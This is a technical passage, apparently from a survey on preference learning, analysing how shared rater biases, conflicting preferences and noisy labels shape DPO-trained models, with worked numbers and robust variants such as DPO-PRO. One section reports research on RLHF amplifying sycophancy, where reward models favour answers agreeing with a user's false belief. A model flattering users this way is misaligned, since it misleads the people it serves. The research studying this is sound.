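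Part of the measured correlation also comes from differences between items rather than shared blind spots. Kohli drew ten human labels per item at random, and they were equivalent to only 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. Random draws are independent once the item is fixed, so the shortfall must come from some items being more contested than others. This variation isn't an error in a soft target, because q is supposed to record how contested each pair is.

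A more basic limitation is that the correlation doesn't measure bias. In the opening example, each rater could pick the longer response with probability 0.6 independently of the others. The correlation would be zero and the formula would count every rater in full, yet the share would still converge to 0.6. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make the same distinction for stress among paid raters in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. Averaging doesn't remove a persistent shift in one direction, even if raters are independent, while correlation only reduces the effective number of votes. They hypothesize that stress causes such shifts and propose to test this, but have not yet measured it.

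### From the votes to the model

Let g be the reward gap that matches people's unbiased preference, and suppose a shared bias adds b to the log-odds of a vote. The vote share then converges to σ(g + b), and the best gap under the soft-target loss is

h = g + b

The bias therefore passes into the implied reward gap undiminished. Dividing by β gives its effect on the log-ratio difference m, and taking the exponential gives its effect on the policy, the trained model's distribution over responses. The odds between the two responses change by an extra factor of

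exp(b/β)

For a 60:40 tilt, b = log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 58. If the reference model was equally likely to give either response, the trained model gives the longer one 98 percent of the time. If long answers made up a tenth of the reference model's output and were no better than short ones, they would make up 87 percent after training. The factor is 2.25 at β = 0.5 and about 3,300 at β = 0.05.

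The gap is bounded but still wrong. The 0.6 target accurately predicts how these raters vote. The harm comes from optimising against it with a small β, which turns a slight majority in the votes into near-certainty in the output.

A shared bias does more damage under majority labels than under vote shares. If five raters each have a 60 percent chance of picking the longer response, it wins the majority 68 percent of the time. A model that averages over many such pairs learns a gap of 0.77, and the odds shift by a factor of about 2,100. With nine raters per pair, the factor is about 25,000. With very many raters, the longer response always wins and no finite gap is large enough to fit the labels. Vote shares limit the damage but don't remove it, because the factor stays at 58 for any panel size.

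These factors describe the optimum, which real training may not reach. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) tested how much of a shared bias ordinary DPO absorbs. They added a signature to the end of each response in a public dataset and simulated 60 raters who favored women's names by about 1.0 in log-odds on average. The reference model signed with a woman's name half the time. After DPO, a small Qwen model did so with probability 0.96 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with probability 0.97. The experiment used individual votes, which give the same expected loss as vote shares, so soft targets would not have prevented this shift.

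Another experiment used real votes from MultiPref. When one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, it won 73 percent of the votes, a log-odds advantage of 0.99. DPO lengthened the small model's answers from 289 to 385 tokens and the larger model's from 310 to 378. Markdown formatting had almost the same advantage in the votes, 0.98, but DPO raised the share of the small model's answers that used it only from 58 to 62 percent, which is within the uncertainty across training runs. The model's implied rewards did reflect the formatting preference, since they predicted held-out votes 6.6 points better on pairs that differed in formatting than on other pairs. The size of a bias in the votes is therefore a poor guide to how much the model's answers will change in a finite training run.

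General benchmarks may miss such changes. Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024), in *The Paradox of Preference*, trained Zephyr-7B with DPO on GPT-4 Turbo's preferences after flipping some of the labels at random. The MT-Bench score was 6.99 with clean labels, 7.08 with half of them flipped and 6.98 with three-quarters flipped. Labels carry no information when half of them are flipped at random, so the score can hardly be sensitive to what the model learned from them. Finding a length bias therefore requires measuring length directly.

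### Why votes alone can't reveal the bias

A vote share of 0.6 could come from a true preference of 0.6 with no bias, a true preference of 0.5 with a bias of 0.405 toward response 1, or a true preference of 0.7 with a bias of 0.44 against it. The votes depend only on the sum g + b, so all three cases produce the same data, however many people vote.

Pairs of equal length help to measure quality apart from length, but Ferrara and colleagues prove that the ambiguity remains for the dataset as a whole, even a large one with many such pairs. For any attribute, such as being the longer response, if you add a constant c to the reward of every response that has it and subtract c from every rater's bias toward it, the predicted probability of every vote stays the same.

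Knowing who cast each vote only helps measure how raters differ. Suppose three raters compare otherwise equally good responses and favor the longer one by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 in log-odds. If they have rated enough of the same pairs, the votes show that the third rater likes length more than the first, but not whether length is worthless and all three are biased, or length is worth 0.4 and only the second rater is right.

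The missing constant has to come from outside the votes, for example from raters known to be free of the bias or from a decision that the attribute shouldn't count. Ferrara and colleagues call that decision a normative choice. It is fairly easy to make for names in a signature but much harder for length, since a longer answer is sometimes better. Their figure of 0.99 for MultiPref is probably too high because it counts every win by the longer response as bias.

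*JudgmentBench* (2026) shows how hard it is to separate bias from quality, even with an experiment designed to do so. Human raters compared legal texts that the researchers had written to differ in quality, and the better texts were usually longer. For 300 comparisons, the researchers regenerated the weaker text to be the longer one. They estimate that about 66 percent of the better texts' advantage above chance was associated with length. But a good legal text often has to cover edge cases, which takes space. Lengthening the weaker text may have improved it, in which case part of the 66 percent isn't bias.

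### Length, tone and flattery

Estimates of length bias vary a lot with the raters and the task. In the human preference data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, preferred responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones. Model raters can favor length much more strongly. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models compare summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. The longer summary won 74 percent of the time, though the average difference between winner and loser was only 13 to 14 words. After they set every summary's length to about a tenth of its article's, the longer one won 57 percent of the time, a drop in log-odds from 1.05 to 0.28. Rewriting a summary to fit a limit also changes its content, so length alone may not explain the full drop.

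Pairs that people consider equal give a cleaner test of length bias. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for model raters, the models picked the longer response in 68.7 percent of the cases where humans recorded a tie and the model did not. The rate ranged from 53.6 percent in Yoruba to 79.4 percent in Spanish. A soft target of 0.687 on an equal pair would shift the odds toward the longer response about 2,600-fold at β = 0.1, although counting the cases where the model also called a tie would bring the average label closer to 0.5. The bias also varied by model, with GPT-4o-mini favoring longer responses by 11.3 points more than human raters did and Qwen2.5-7B favoring them slightly less.

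Tone had a small effect in the data from *Preference learning in shades of gray*, where preferred responses expressed slightly more joy and love and slightly less anger. A confident tone could matter more on questions that raters can't check, since they may have nothing else to judge by. A preference for confidence is also harder to classify as a bias, because a confident tone is often appropriate for a correct answer.

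*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes flattery more formally, using prompts in which the user states a false belief. For each prompt, it pairs every response that agrees with the user with every response that corrects the mistake, then averages the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the sign of this average determines whether the learned reward favors agreement.

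Because the reward depends on average log-odds, a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many mild preferences for flattering agreement, even when most votes favor agreement. Suppose agreement wins with probability 0.55 on nine pairs out of ten and with probability 0.1 on the last. The log-odds are 0.20 for each of the nine and −2.20 for the tenth, so the average is −0.04 and the reward slightly favors correction. Majority labels would record nine wins for agreement and one for correction, so the reward would favor agreement instead.

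Balancing the topics in a dataset doesn't remove the raters' shared bias. If raters prefer answers that agree with the user, they will favor agreement with users on both sides of a dispute, and the reward model can learn to score agreement highly in general.

Shapira and colleagues measured how common the problem is using factual questions where the user was mistaken. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made a model more likely to agree on those prompts and less likely to agree on the others. This is good evidence that the tilt in the reward affects behavior, but weaker evidence about raters, because a reward model that lacks the relevant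 facts may also score the false answer higher.

### Position and self-preference in model raters

When Zarei and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, the models chose the same position again, and so a different summary, in 24 to 53 percent of cases. They usually favored the summary next to the article, which was the first one when the article came first and the second when it came last. A panel of different models can therefore share a position bias if they all use the same prompt layout.

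If the order of responses is random, position bias can't favor any particular kind of response and mostly pulls the average label toward 0.5. It becomes a bias about content when order is correlated with content. For example, if a developer always lists the older model's response first and raters favor the first position 60:40, training shifts the odds 58-fold toward the older model's style.

Self-preference doesn't cancel in this way, because it depends on who wrote the response. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models rank answers to medical questions, including their own. Each favored its own answers, even the models whose answers ranked among the weakest overall, and neither answer quality nor position explained the effect. But Zarei and colleagues used one model as both a writer and a rater, and found that overall it didn't favor its own summaries more than the other raters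 did.

The identification problem arises here too, since a model may favor its own answers because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), which studies preferences for models from the same family, treats adjusting for quality as central to measuring the bias. In training data, self-preference does the most harm when the rater wrote one response in every pair, as PaLM 2-L did in the geometric averaging experiments, because the bias then favors the rater's own response in every pair.

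### Who votes, and how they use the scale

Raters can be honest and careful and still give a biased share if they don't represent the population. Suppose younger people prefer response 1 with probability 0.7 and older people with probability 0.4. In a population that is half young and half old, p* = 0.55. If nine raters in ten are young, the share converges to 0.67. The log-odds differ by 0.51, enough to shift the odds 160-fold at β = 0.1. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite Santy and colleagues, who found that language datasets and models disproportionately match the views of Western, white, college-educated and younger people. Such raters may agree often because they have similar views, which also bias their average.

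Online voters decide for themselves whether to vote, and a comment's position on the page affects how many people see it. Suppose two equally good comments each get an upvote from one reader in ten. If an early vote moves the first one up the page, so that 1,000 people read it and only 200 read the other, their scores might be 101 and 21. The vote-based estimate with one imaginary vote per side is then 0.82, although p* is 0.5. Treating these scores as 122 independent votes would make the label look very reliable.

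Graded labels also depend on how raters use the scale. With Apple's targets, a rater who never chooses the strongest grade turns a label of 0.95 into 0.85, which reduces the reward gap from 2.94 to 1.73. If every rater did this on all pairs, the effect would be roughly that of a wrong temperature, and tuning β could offset most of it. But if code raters use strong grades freely and story raters avoid them, the model learns larger reward gaps for code even if the preferences are equally strong.

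Asking for scores on separate criteria doesn't necessarily solve this. In *JudgmentBench*, about three-quarters of the criterion-level comparisons examined for human raters were ties, even though the texts were designed to differ in quality. When the scores differed, the better text more often got more points. If raters rarely use the scale's finer distinctions, their scores make the texts look more alike than they are.

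### When errors concentrate on hard pairs

So far the bias has been the same on every pair, but raters probably make more mistakes on technical questions. Suppose the correct answer is the shorter one. Raters who understand the question pick it 95 percent of the time, while raters who don't understand the question favor the longer answer and pick the correct one only 30 percent of the time. If everyone understands the question, the correct answer gets a label of 0.95 and a gap of 2.94. If 60 percent of raters understand it, the label falls to 0.69 and the gap to 0.80. If only 30 percent do, the label is 0.495, and training slightly favors the wrong answer.

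A soft target treats all this disagreement as a sign that the responses are close, so it pushes the model least on questions where competent raters are scarce. Those may be the questions where a correct answer matters most. A majority label can do better when the correct answer's vote share is 0.69 in a large panel, because it records a full win for that answer. If the share is 0.495, the majority label does worse than the soft target because the wrong answer gets the full win.

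*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found a related pattern in answers to clinical cases. The preferred answers were systematically longer, and answers that did better in pairwise comparisons tended to do worse on safety-critical measures of quality. Failures of accuracy and harmlessness were much more common on long case descriptions than on short ones, but better-ranked answers tended to be worse on these measures for both lengths of case. Collecting more votes of the same kind would only have given a more precise estimate of the wrong ranking.

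### Confounders and causal DPO

Some biases come from the circumstances in which people compare responses. In *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) call these circumstances confounders, which are factors such as topic, style or the user's aims that influence both the text and the vote. In Anthropic's dialogue data, the confounder is whether the task was to be helpful or harmless, which affected the prompts people wrote and the responses they preferred. In the Reddit data, it is the subreddit, because each one has its own tone and its upvotes reflect its own norms.

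For example, suppose a joking reply beats a serious one 80 percent of the time in a humor forum and 30 percent of the time in an academic one. If nine-tenths of such pairs come from the humor forum, the overall share is 0.75, which mostly reflects where the data came from. Le and colleagues use a standard method from causal inference, the backdoor adjustment. It calculates the preference within each context u and then averages over contexts with fixed weights:

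P(response 1 wins) = Σᵤ P(response 1 wins | prompt, responses, u) P(u)

Weighting the two forums equally gives 0.55. Equal weights are right only if both communities should count equally.

Their method, causal DPO, inserts the name of a context into the prompt, computes the usual DPO loss, and averages it over several contexts. They used both task types for the dialogue data and four subreddits sampled from 18 for Reddit. But each pair has votes from only one context, and the algorithm reuses the same winner for every context it inserts, so a joke that won in the humor forum also counts as a win in the academic forum. This trains the model to ignore the context, whereas the formula requires knowing how each community would have voted. Similar pairs from other communities could provide that information, but the loss doesn't use them separately.

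The results were mixed. Le and colleagues trained three models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on each dataset and had a larger model compare their answers with the dataset's preferred responses. Causal DPO had a higher win rate than DPO in five of the six settings, by 0.3 to 2.2 points. In the sixth, the largest model on the dialogue data, Causal DPO's win rate was 57.5 percent and DPO's was 58.2 percent. Causal DPO also predicted held-out preferences better in all six settings, by 0.8 to 5.9 points. But the held-out labels come from the same process as the training labels and contain the same confounding, so predicting them better isn't evidence that the model has lost the bias.

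The adjustment also assumes that the developer has observed every confounder. Le and colleagues acknowledge that an unobserved one can leave the correction incomplete. Even observing every confounder wouldn't remove a bias that is the same in every context. If users in all 18 subreddits prefer longer comments 60:40 because of length alone, the average over subreddits is still 0.6.

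## What if raters disagree because they want different things?

When people want different things, the average of their votes can mislead even if every vote is accurate. Errors that all raters share, by contrast, distort a soft target because the votes are wrong. Suppose each person has their own reward gap between two responses and votes according to the Bradley–Terry model. Training on the vote share fits a single gap for everyone.

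### An average of votes is not an average of rewards

If two equal-sized groups of raters have gaps of +3 and −1, their members pick response 1 with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.27, so q = 0.61 and the fitted gap is 0.45. The mean gap is 1, so even with unlimited votes, the soft target understates the average advantage of response 1 by more than half.

The fitted gap can also have the wrong sign. Suppose 60 percent of people have a gap of +2 and 40 percent have a gap of −5. Then q = 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.007 = 0.53, and training fits a gap of 0.12, which slightly favors response 1. But the mean gap is −0.8, so response 2 is better on average. At β = 0.1, training on the soft target multiplies the odds of response 1 by 3.5, while training on the mean gap would divide them by about 3,000.

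Both errors arise because the sigmoid flattens out. A person with a gap of −5 already picks response 2 more than 99 percent of the time, so a stronger preference would barely change the votes. If the minority's gap were −10 instead, q would still be 0.53, but the mean gap would fall to −2.8.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, approximate the difference with a variance term. If g is a person's gap and ḡ is the mean gap, then

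q ≈ σ(ḡ) + ½ σ″(ḡ) Var(g)

The second derivative σ″ has the opposite sign from ḡ, so disagreement pulls the share toward 0.5 and can push it past that point. The approximation is rough when people differ this much. It gives 0.55 in the first example, where the true share is 0.61 and σ(ḡ) is 0.73, and 0.79 in the second, where the true share is 0.53.

More anonymous votes can't solve the problem, because a share of 0.53 could also come from a population in which everyone has a gap of 0.12, and then the soft target would be right. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average reward from such data. A second vote from each person would help. If people answer independently each time, 47 percent of the divided population would pick response 1 twice, compared with 28 percent of the uniform one. Shirali and colleagues use such linked votes to estimate the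 variance term and correct the DPO loss. In a small synthetic problem, the correction moved the trained model toward the responses with the highest average reward.

### Preference learning as a Borda count

With more than two responses, ordinary preference learning ranks them by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats another one. In an election with ranked ballots, this is equivalent to giving each candidate a point for every rival ranked below them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this result in *Distributional Preference Learning*, which studies "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a vote but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater received.

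The result follows from the slope of the loss, σ(h) − q. Raising the reward of response a changes the gap in every pair that contains a, so at the optimum those slopes must cancel:

Σ_b σ(r_a − r_b) = Σ_b p*(a, b)

The right side is a's Borda count multiplied by the number of other responses. If we also credit each response with half a win against itself, the left side becomes the same increasing function of reward for every response, so a higher Borda count means a higher reward. The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, all pairs are compared equally often, and each response has a separate reward.

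Soft labels don't change this ranking, because vote shares have the same expected loss as individual votes and the theorem is about the minimum of that loss. Majority labels change it because, with large panels, they turn every p* above 0.5 into 1, so the reward ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote.

Suppose 60 percent of people rank three responses A, B, C and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others with 60 percent of the vote, so majority labels put A first. B gets 40 percent against A and 100 percent against C. Its average share, or Borda count, is 0.7 compared with A's 0.6, so vote shares put B first. B is nobody's last choice, while A is the last choice of 40 percent. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests this preference for consensus options could be one reason trained models feel like "the safe average".

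Whether the consensus option is the better one depends on how strongly people feel. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of reader and these rewards for a summary:

| Reader | Short | Medium | Long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward, but it wins 50.3 percent of its comparisons with each of the others, so it has the highest Borda count. If the reference model produces each length equally often, a model trained with soft-target DPO at β = 0.1 writes medium summaries 36 percent of the time. Training on the average reward instead would lower that share to 2 percent.

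Siththaranjan and colleagues also find that if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random noise to every response's utility, the Borda count matches the ranking by average utility. The two rankings can differ when some responses divide people more than others. In their example, a company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from mostly high-income students, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. If 80 percent of people lose one unit of utility from the information and 20 percent gain 20, including it raises average utility by 3.2 units but gets only a fifth of the votes.

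The Borda count also depends on which responses developers compare. Shirali and colleagues constructed a case with two user types in which raising a third response's share of the sampled responses from 2 to 4 percent reverses the order of the first two. To see how common this is, they estimated rewards for the answer options in 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, using the answers of different political groups. Changing how often each option was sampled could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions and the top choice for 136. IPO has the same problem because its objective is also a Borda count.

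### How much average utility can this cost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, bound the loss. They define a method's distortion as the highest average utility any permitted model could achieve, divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the worst-case population. A distortion of 2 means the method can lose up to half the achievable utility.

Their analysis makes several assumptions:

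- Each person's utility for each response lies between 0 and 1.
- Each person votes by a personal Bradley–Terry model, choosing response x over y with probability σ(κ(u(x) − u(y))). Gölz and colleagues call this constant β, but it is unrelated to DPO's β, so it is κ here.
- There is a single prompt, and the number of votes goes to infinity.

If each person votes once, no method can guarantee a distortion below

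D = (κ/2) (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ))

when there are many responses. If people pick a worthless response over a perfect one 1 percent of the time, κ is 4.60 and D is 2.34.

The proof uses a hypothetical population with κ = 4.60, in which 10.4 percent of people have a utility of 1 for response A and 0 for every other response. The rest have a utility of 0 for A and 0.05 for every other response. Every pair then splits 50 to 50, so the votes don't distinguish A, even though its average utility is 0.104 and that of every other response is 0.045. A soft target of 0.5 is exactly right for every pair and sets every gap to zero.

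DPO and the older two-stage method do worse than this limit, and both have the same distortion in this analysis. If the trained model may move any distance from the reference model, their distortion is at most D², which is 5.5 at κ = 4.60, and for large κ it can be at least about κ, twice the limit. With a cap on the KL divergence, it can grow exponentially in κ. This happens when raters mostly compare responses with one that the reference model almost never produces. The rewards then fit those comparisons at the expense of the comparison between the responses the model can actually use. If developers choose the two responses in a pair jointly instead of independently, the distortion has no upper bound.

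Nash learning from human feedback achieves the limit D with or without the cap. It looks for a model that no other permitted model would beat in more than half of comparisons, so it does not fit a single reward to conflicting votes.

These bounds are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues don't estimate the distortion of any deployed model. They also leave open how badly DPO can do when the compared responses come from the reference model, which is closer to common practice. But the bounds already assume unlimited votes, so measuring p* more accurately can't improve them.

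### Do vote shares represent minorities?

The case for vote shares is strongest when they are compared with majority labels. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* argues that binary labels "amplify the bias" in preference data. In the reversal example, a large panel's majority label would set an infinite gap in favor of response 1. The vote share also wrongly favors response 1, but it limits the gap to 0.12.

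Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) provide a more principled defense in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of a response, and that the model faces the same mix of choices in training and in use. Under these assumptions, a model trained on pooled votes has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as answering each query by picking a rater at random and following that person's choice. Each person's influence is proportional to their share of the votes.

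This proportionality depends on how the model uses its rewards. In their setup, it chooses between two responses with the Bradley–Terry probability, which corresponds to DPO at β = 1 with a reference model that gives both responses equal probability. The model then chooses the response preferred by a 40 percent minority 40 percent of the time. At β = 0.1, as in the length-bias example, a 60:40 split leads the model to give the majority's response 98 percent of the time. So the fitted reward can represent the minority fairly even when the model rarely gives the response the minority prefers. Raising β would restore some balance but also weaken training on pairs where everyone agrees.

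Critics object that even a proportional share discards who voted and how strongly they felt. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that picking raters at random can lose almost all of the achievable welfare when a large majority with a weak preference outvotes a small minority with a strong one. They did not find that pattern in four datasets of real human choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, where the method lost only a limited fraction of the achievable welfare. On the chatbot data, which covered 2,387 people, pooled training and even the policy that maximised total welfare left some people worse off than if the model had chosen at random. A floor on each person's welfare prevented this but reduced average welfare, and the reduction grew as the floor rose.

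Measured strength of preference may also be misleading. In the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of −5 means only that a person almost always picks response 2. That person may care intensely, or may be a careful reader who notices a small difference every time. Averaging the gaps treats consistent choices as strong preferences and so gives careful raters more influence, whereas a vote share counts each person once. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The reversal example is therefore a clear failure only if the gaps measure how much people have at stake.

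Experiments on classification suggest that soft labels do little for raters in the minority. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compared training methods on HateXplain, a dataset of posts that raters labelled for hate speech. On disputed posts at the boundary between hateful and merely offensive, the model trained on soft labels scored 0.605 and the one trained on majority labels scored 0.595, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.28). On posts where raters disagreed, about 70 percent of predictions matched the majority under either method. This is expected, because a classifier that must give one answer will usually give the majority's, even if it has learned the vote shares well.

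On balance, training on vote shares is better for minorities than training on majority labels, mainly because it limits how far the model moves away from what they prefer. It still doesn't produce a model that serves a minority, and no single policy could serve both groups when they want opposite things.

### Keeping the groups apart

If developers know each rater's group, they can train a reward model for each group. They can then average the rewards, use the averages to relabel the pairs, and train one policy, as Shirali and colleagues recommend. This recovers the mean gap of 1 in the first example.

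Shirali and colleagues also found a way to recover the average reward within DPO when one person from every group votes on every pair, using only the pairs on which all groups agree. In the first example, the two voters both pick response 1 with probability 0.256 and both pick response 2 with probability 0.035. The log of the ratio of these probabilities is 2, and dividing by the number of groups gives the mean gap of 1. But the method discards the pairs on which the voters disagree, which make up 71 percent of the pairs in this example. They prove that with more than three groups, any DPO-style loss that recovers the average reward must discard every disputed pair. In a test with three simulated groups that preferred different lengths, the method raised DPO's agreement with the true average reward from 67.4 to 71.7 percent.

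A model that has information about its user doesn't need to compromise. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to policies that depend on the user's groups, which may overlap. Its method achieves the limit D within every named group at once, using one comparison per person. In a test with comparisons simulated from people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The method can't help a group that nobody named or whose members the system can't recognise.

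Modeling raters individually avoids having to define groups but requires many labels from each person. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell which of four raters had produced a label and its written explanation. It identified the rater correctly 57 percent of the time from one example and 96 percent of the time from an average of 50. Developers must also decide how to use such models' predictions. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* points out that averaging them can obscure the minority views the models have learned.

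For anonymous votes, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proposes a small set of reward models whose disagreements match the vote shares. Each new model trains on the errors the earlier ones leave. A developer can then build a policy from each reward model and show users several answers, let them choose a policy, or sample one at random. On four datasets, sets of two to four models matched the vote shares better than any single model that always picks one side could. Such a model is a weak baseline for soft targets, since a single reward model can also predict a probability of 0.8. The set's advantage over a single model that predicts probabilities is that each member has a consistent point of view. Those views need not belong to any actual group, because many populations would produce the same shares. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), identifying the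 true mix of preferences requires people to rank three or more responses, which links several comparisons to one person.

Siththaranjan and colleagues replace each response's single reward with a distribution, so that a wide spread flags responses for which hidden context matters. They tested this on Anthropic's dialogue data, which mixes helpfulness and harmlessness judgments. On prompts designed to bypass safety training, an ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of judgment preferred the harmful answer 25 percent of the time. A model that predicted distributions and scored each response by the low end of its range did so 13 percent of the time. Its accuracy on helpfulness comparisons was 66 percent, compared with 68 percent for the ordinary model.

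Scoring by the bottom of the range suits a conflict between helpfulness and safety, where it's probably best to avoid a response that one group of raters strongly rejects. It can backfire when a minority badly needs something that others don't want. For example, information about Pell Grants would also have a wide spread, and this scoring could suppress it further.

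## Which methods correct or hedge against biased labels?

A shared bias and a real preference can produce the same votes, so any correction needs further assumptions or evidence. DPO-PRO and LatentCP-DPO assume that the labels may be somewhat wrong and train more cautiously. RE-PO estimates how reliable each rater is, and FA-DPO estimates which pairs probably have the wrong label. PLC-DPO checks each label against the preferences the model has learned so far. A developer can also use evidence from outside the votes, such as answers that experts have checked.

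### DPO-PRO: training against the worst nearby label

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, treat the soft target q as a noisy measurement. They assume that the true probability p lies in a range around it:

|p − q| ≤ √(ρq(1 − q))

where ρ sets the width of the range. DPO-PRO computes the loss at whichever p in this range makes it largest.

The soft-target loss is linear in the label, so the worst p is always at one end of the range. It is the low end if the implied reward gap h is positive and the high end if h is negative. With δ = √(ρq(1 − q)), and as long as the range stays between 0 and 1, the loss becomes

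L = −q log σ(h) − (1 − q) log σ(−h) + δ|h|

The extra term penalises a gap h in either direction. For q above 0.5, the slope of the loss at positive h is σ(h) − q + δ. The loss is therefore lowest at h = logit(q − δ) if q − δ is above 0.5, and at h = 0 otherwise. The table shows the result at ρ = 0.1.

| Soft target q | Effective target | Best gap, plain soft target | Best gap, DPO-PRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
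| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 1.39 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.20 | 1.42 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 4.60 | 3.14 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite | infinite |

At this setting, every label between 0.35 and 0.65 produces no gap. With three raters, a 2–1 vote produces a gap of 0.07, while a 3–0 vote, like any unanimous vote, still produces an infinite one. Kim and colleagues wanted DPO-PRO to reduce to plain DPO on hard labels, and they suggest that developers who want more caution smooth those labels first. For example, adding one imaginary vote per side would lower the 3–0 label from 1 to 0.8 and reduce its gap to 0.72.

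The width δ is also the standard error of a vote share calculated from 1/ρ votes, so ρ = 0.1 allows for the sampling error of ten raters. Kim and colleagues motivate the method by errors that more data won't remove, but unlike δ, those errors don't necessarily shrink as q approaches 1.

In their first experiment, they trained the small model Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback and treated a reward model's probabilities as the true preferences. They added noise by mixing each probability with its opposite, in proportions of 30 or 60 percent. GPT-4o-mini then compared the trained models' answers with the dataset's preferred responses. The table gives win rates in percent.

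| Method | No noise | 30% noise | 60% noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 43.2 | 35.2 | 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 29.0 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 40.3 | 33.5 | 28.0 |

DPO-PRO leads only at 60 percent noise, where the mixing reverses every majority. For example, a true preference of 0.9 becomes 0.42. All the labels then lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so at ρ = 0.1 the best gap is zero for every pair. DPO-PRO's small lead probably comes from learning little from these reversed labels. When the reward model scored the answers instead, the two narrower ranges also beat DPO at zero noise, but plain DPO was again ahead of all three at 30 percent.

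The second experiment used data from a maternal health program run by the nonprofit ARMMAN, whose health workers can phone only a limited number of mothers each week. Given a request such as prioritising young, low-income mothers, a language model wrote a reward function for allocating the calls. GPT-4o-mini compared the simulated outcomes of two reward functions ten times to produce the soft target. With Llama 3 8B and ρ = 0.1, DPO-PRO won 35.3 percent of comparisons without added noise, while DPO won 55.0 percent. With 30 percent noise, DPO-PRO won 63.9 percent and DPO won 45.0 percent.

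DPO-PRO did much better on worse labels, which is odd. After 30 percent mixing, no label is above 0.7, so no pair has a best gap above 0.22, and DPO-PRO should move the model only slightly from its starting point. Staying close to the starting model may have helped on this task, or the results may vary a lot between runs. The comparison doesn't include the starting model, whose score would help tell these explanations apart.

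The same team repeated the task with Phi-3-mini in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) and found a different pattern. At ρ = 0.1, DPO-PRO was slightly ahead both without noise (17.7 percent to 15.4) and with 30 percent noise (14.4 to 13.8). They also scored the call allocations with human-written reward functions, and on that measure DPO and every version of DPO-PRO did better with added noise than without it. They suggest that GPT-4o-mini's labels were already unreliable and that the extra noise discouraged overfitting.

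Both papers apply the same noise to every pair, so neither tests a bias toward a particular kind of response.

### LatentCP-DPO: setting the caution from data

*LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction, which turns a model's predictions into sets of plausible outcomes that contain the correct one at a guaranteed rate. The method first trains an ordinary DPO model, the pilot, on part of the labelled data. On another part, it computes the probability that the pilot gives to each recorded outcome, and sets a threshold that a share of about 1 − γ of the outcomes pass. For a new pair, the set contains every outcome whose probability passes the threshold, which may be a win for response 1, a win for response 2, both or neither.

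The final training stage uses pairs without labels. If only a win for response 1 is plausible, the method assumes that its preference probability is at least 1 − γ/α, where α is the permitted failure rate for the implied range of rewards. It then trains against the worst probability in that range. When γ is less than half of α, the best gap is

h = log((α − γ)/γ)

If both outcomes are plausible, or neither is, the best gap is zero. With α = 0.3 and γ = 0.06, the method therefore acts like a soft target of 0.8 on some pairs and 0.5 on the rest. This resembles label smoothing applied to the pilot's predictions. Unlike DPO-PRO, the method keeps every gap finite.

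The guarantee assumes that the calibration pairs and new pairs come from the same source and that the Bradley–Terry model is right. It also concerns how these raters would vote, so if they share a preference for length, the pilot learns it and the calibration votes confirm it. Liu and colleagues prove that the caution itself can also leave an error in the trained model that doesn't disappear as the number of unlabelled pairs grows.

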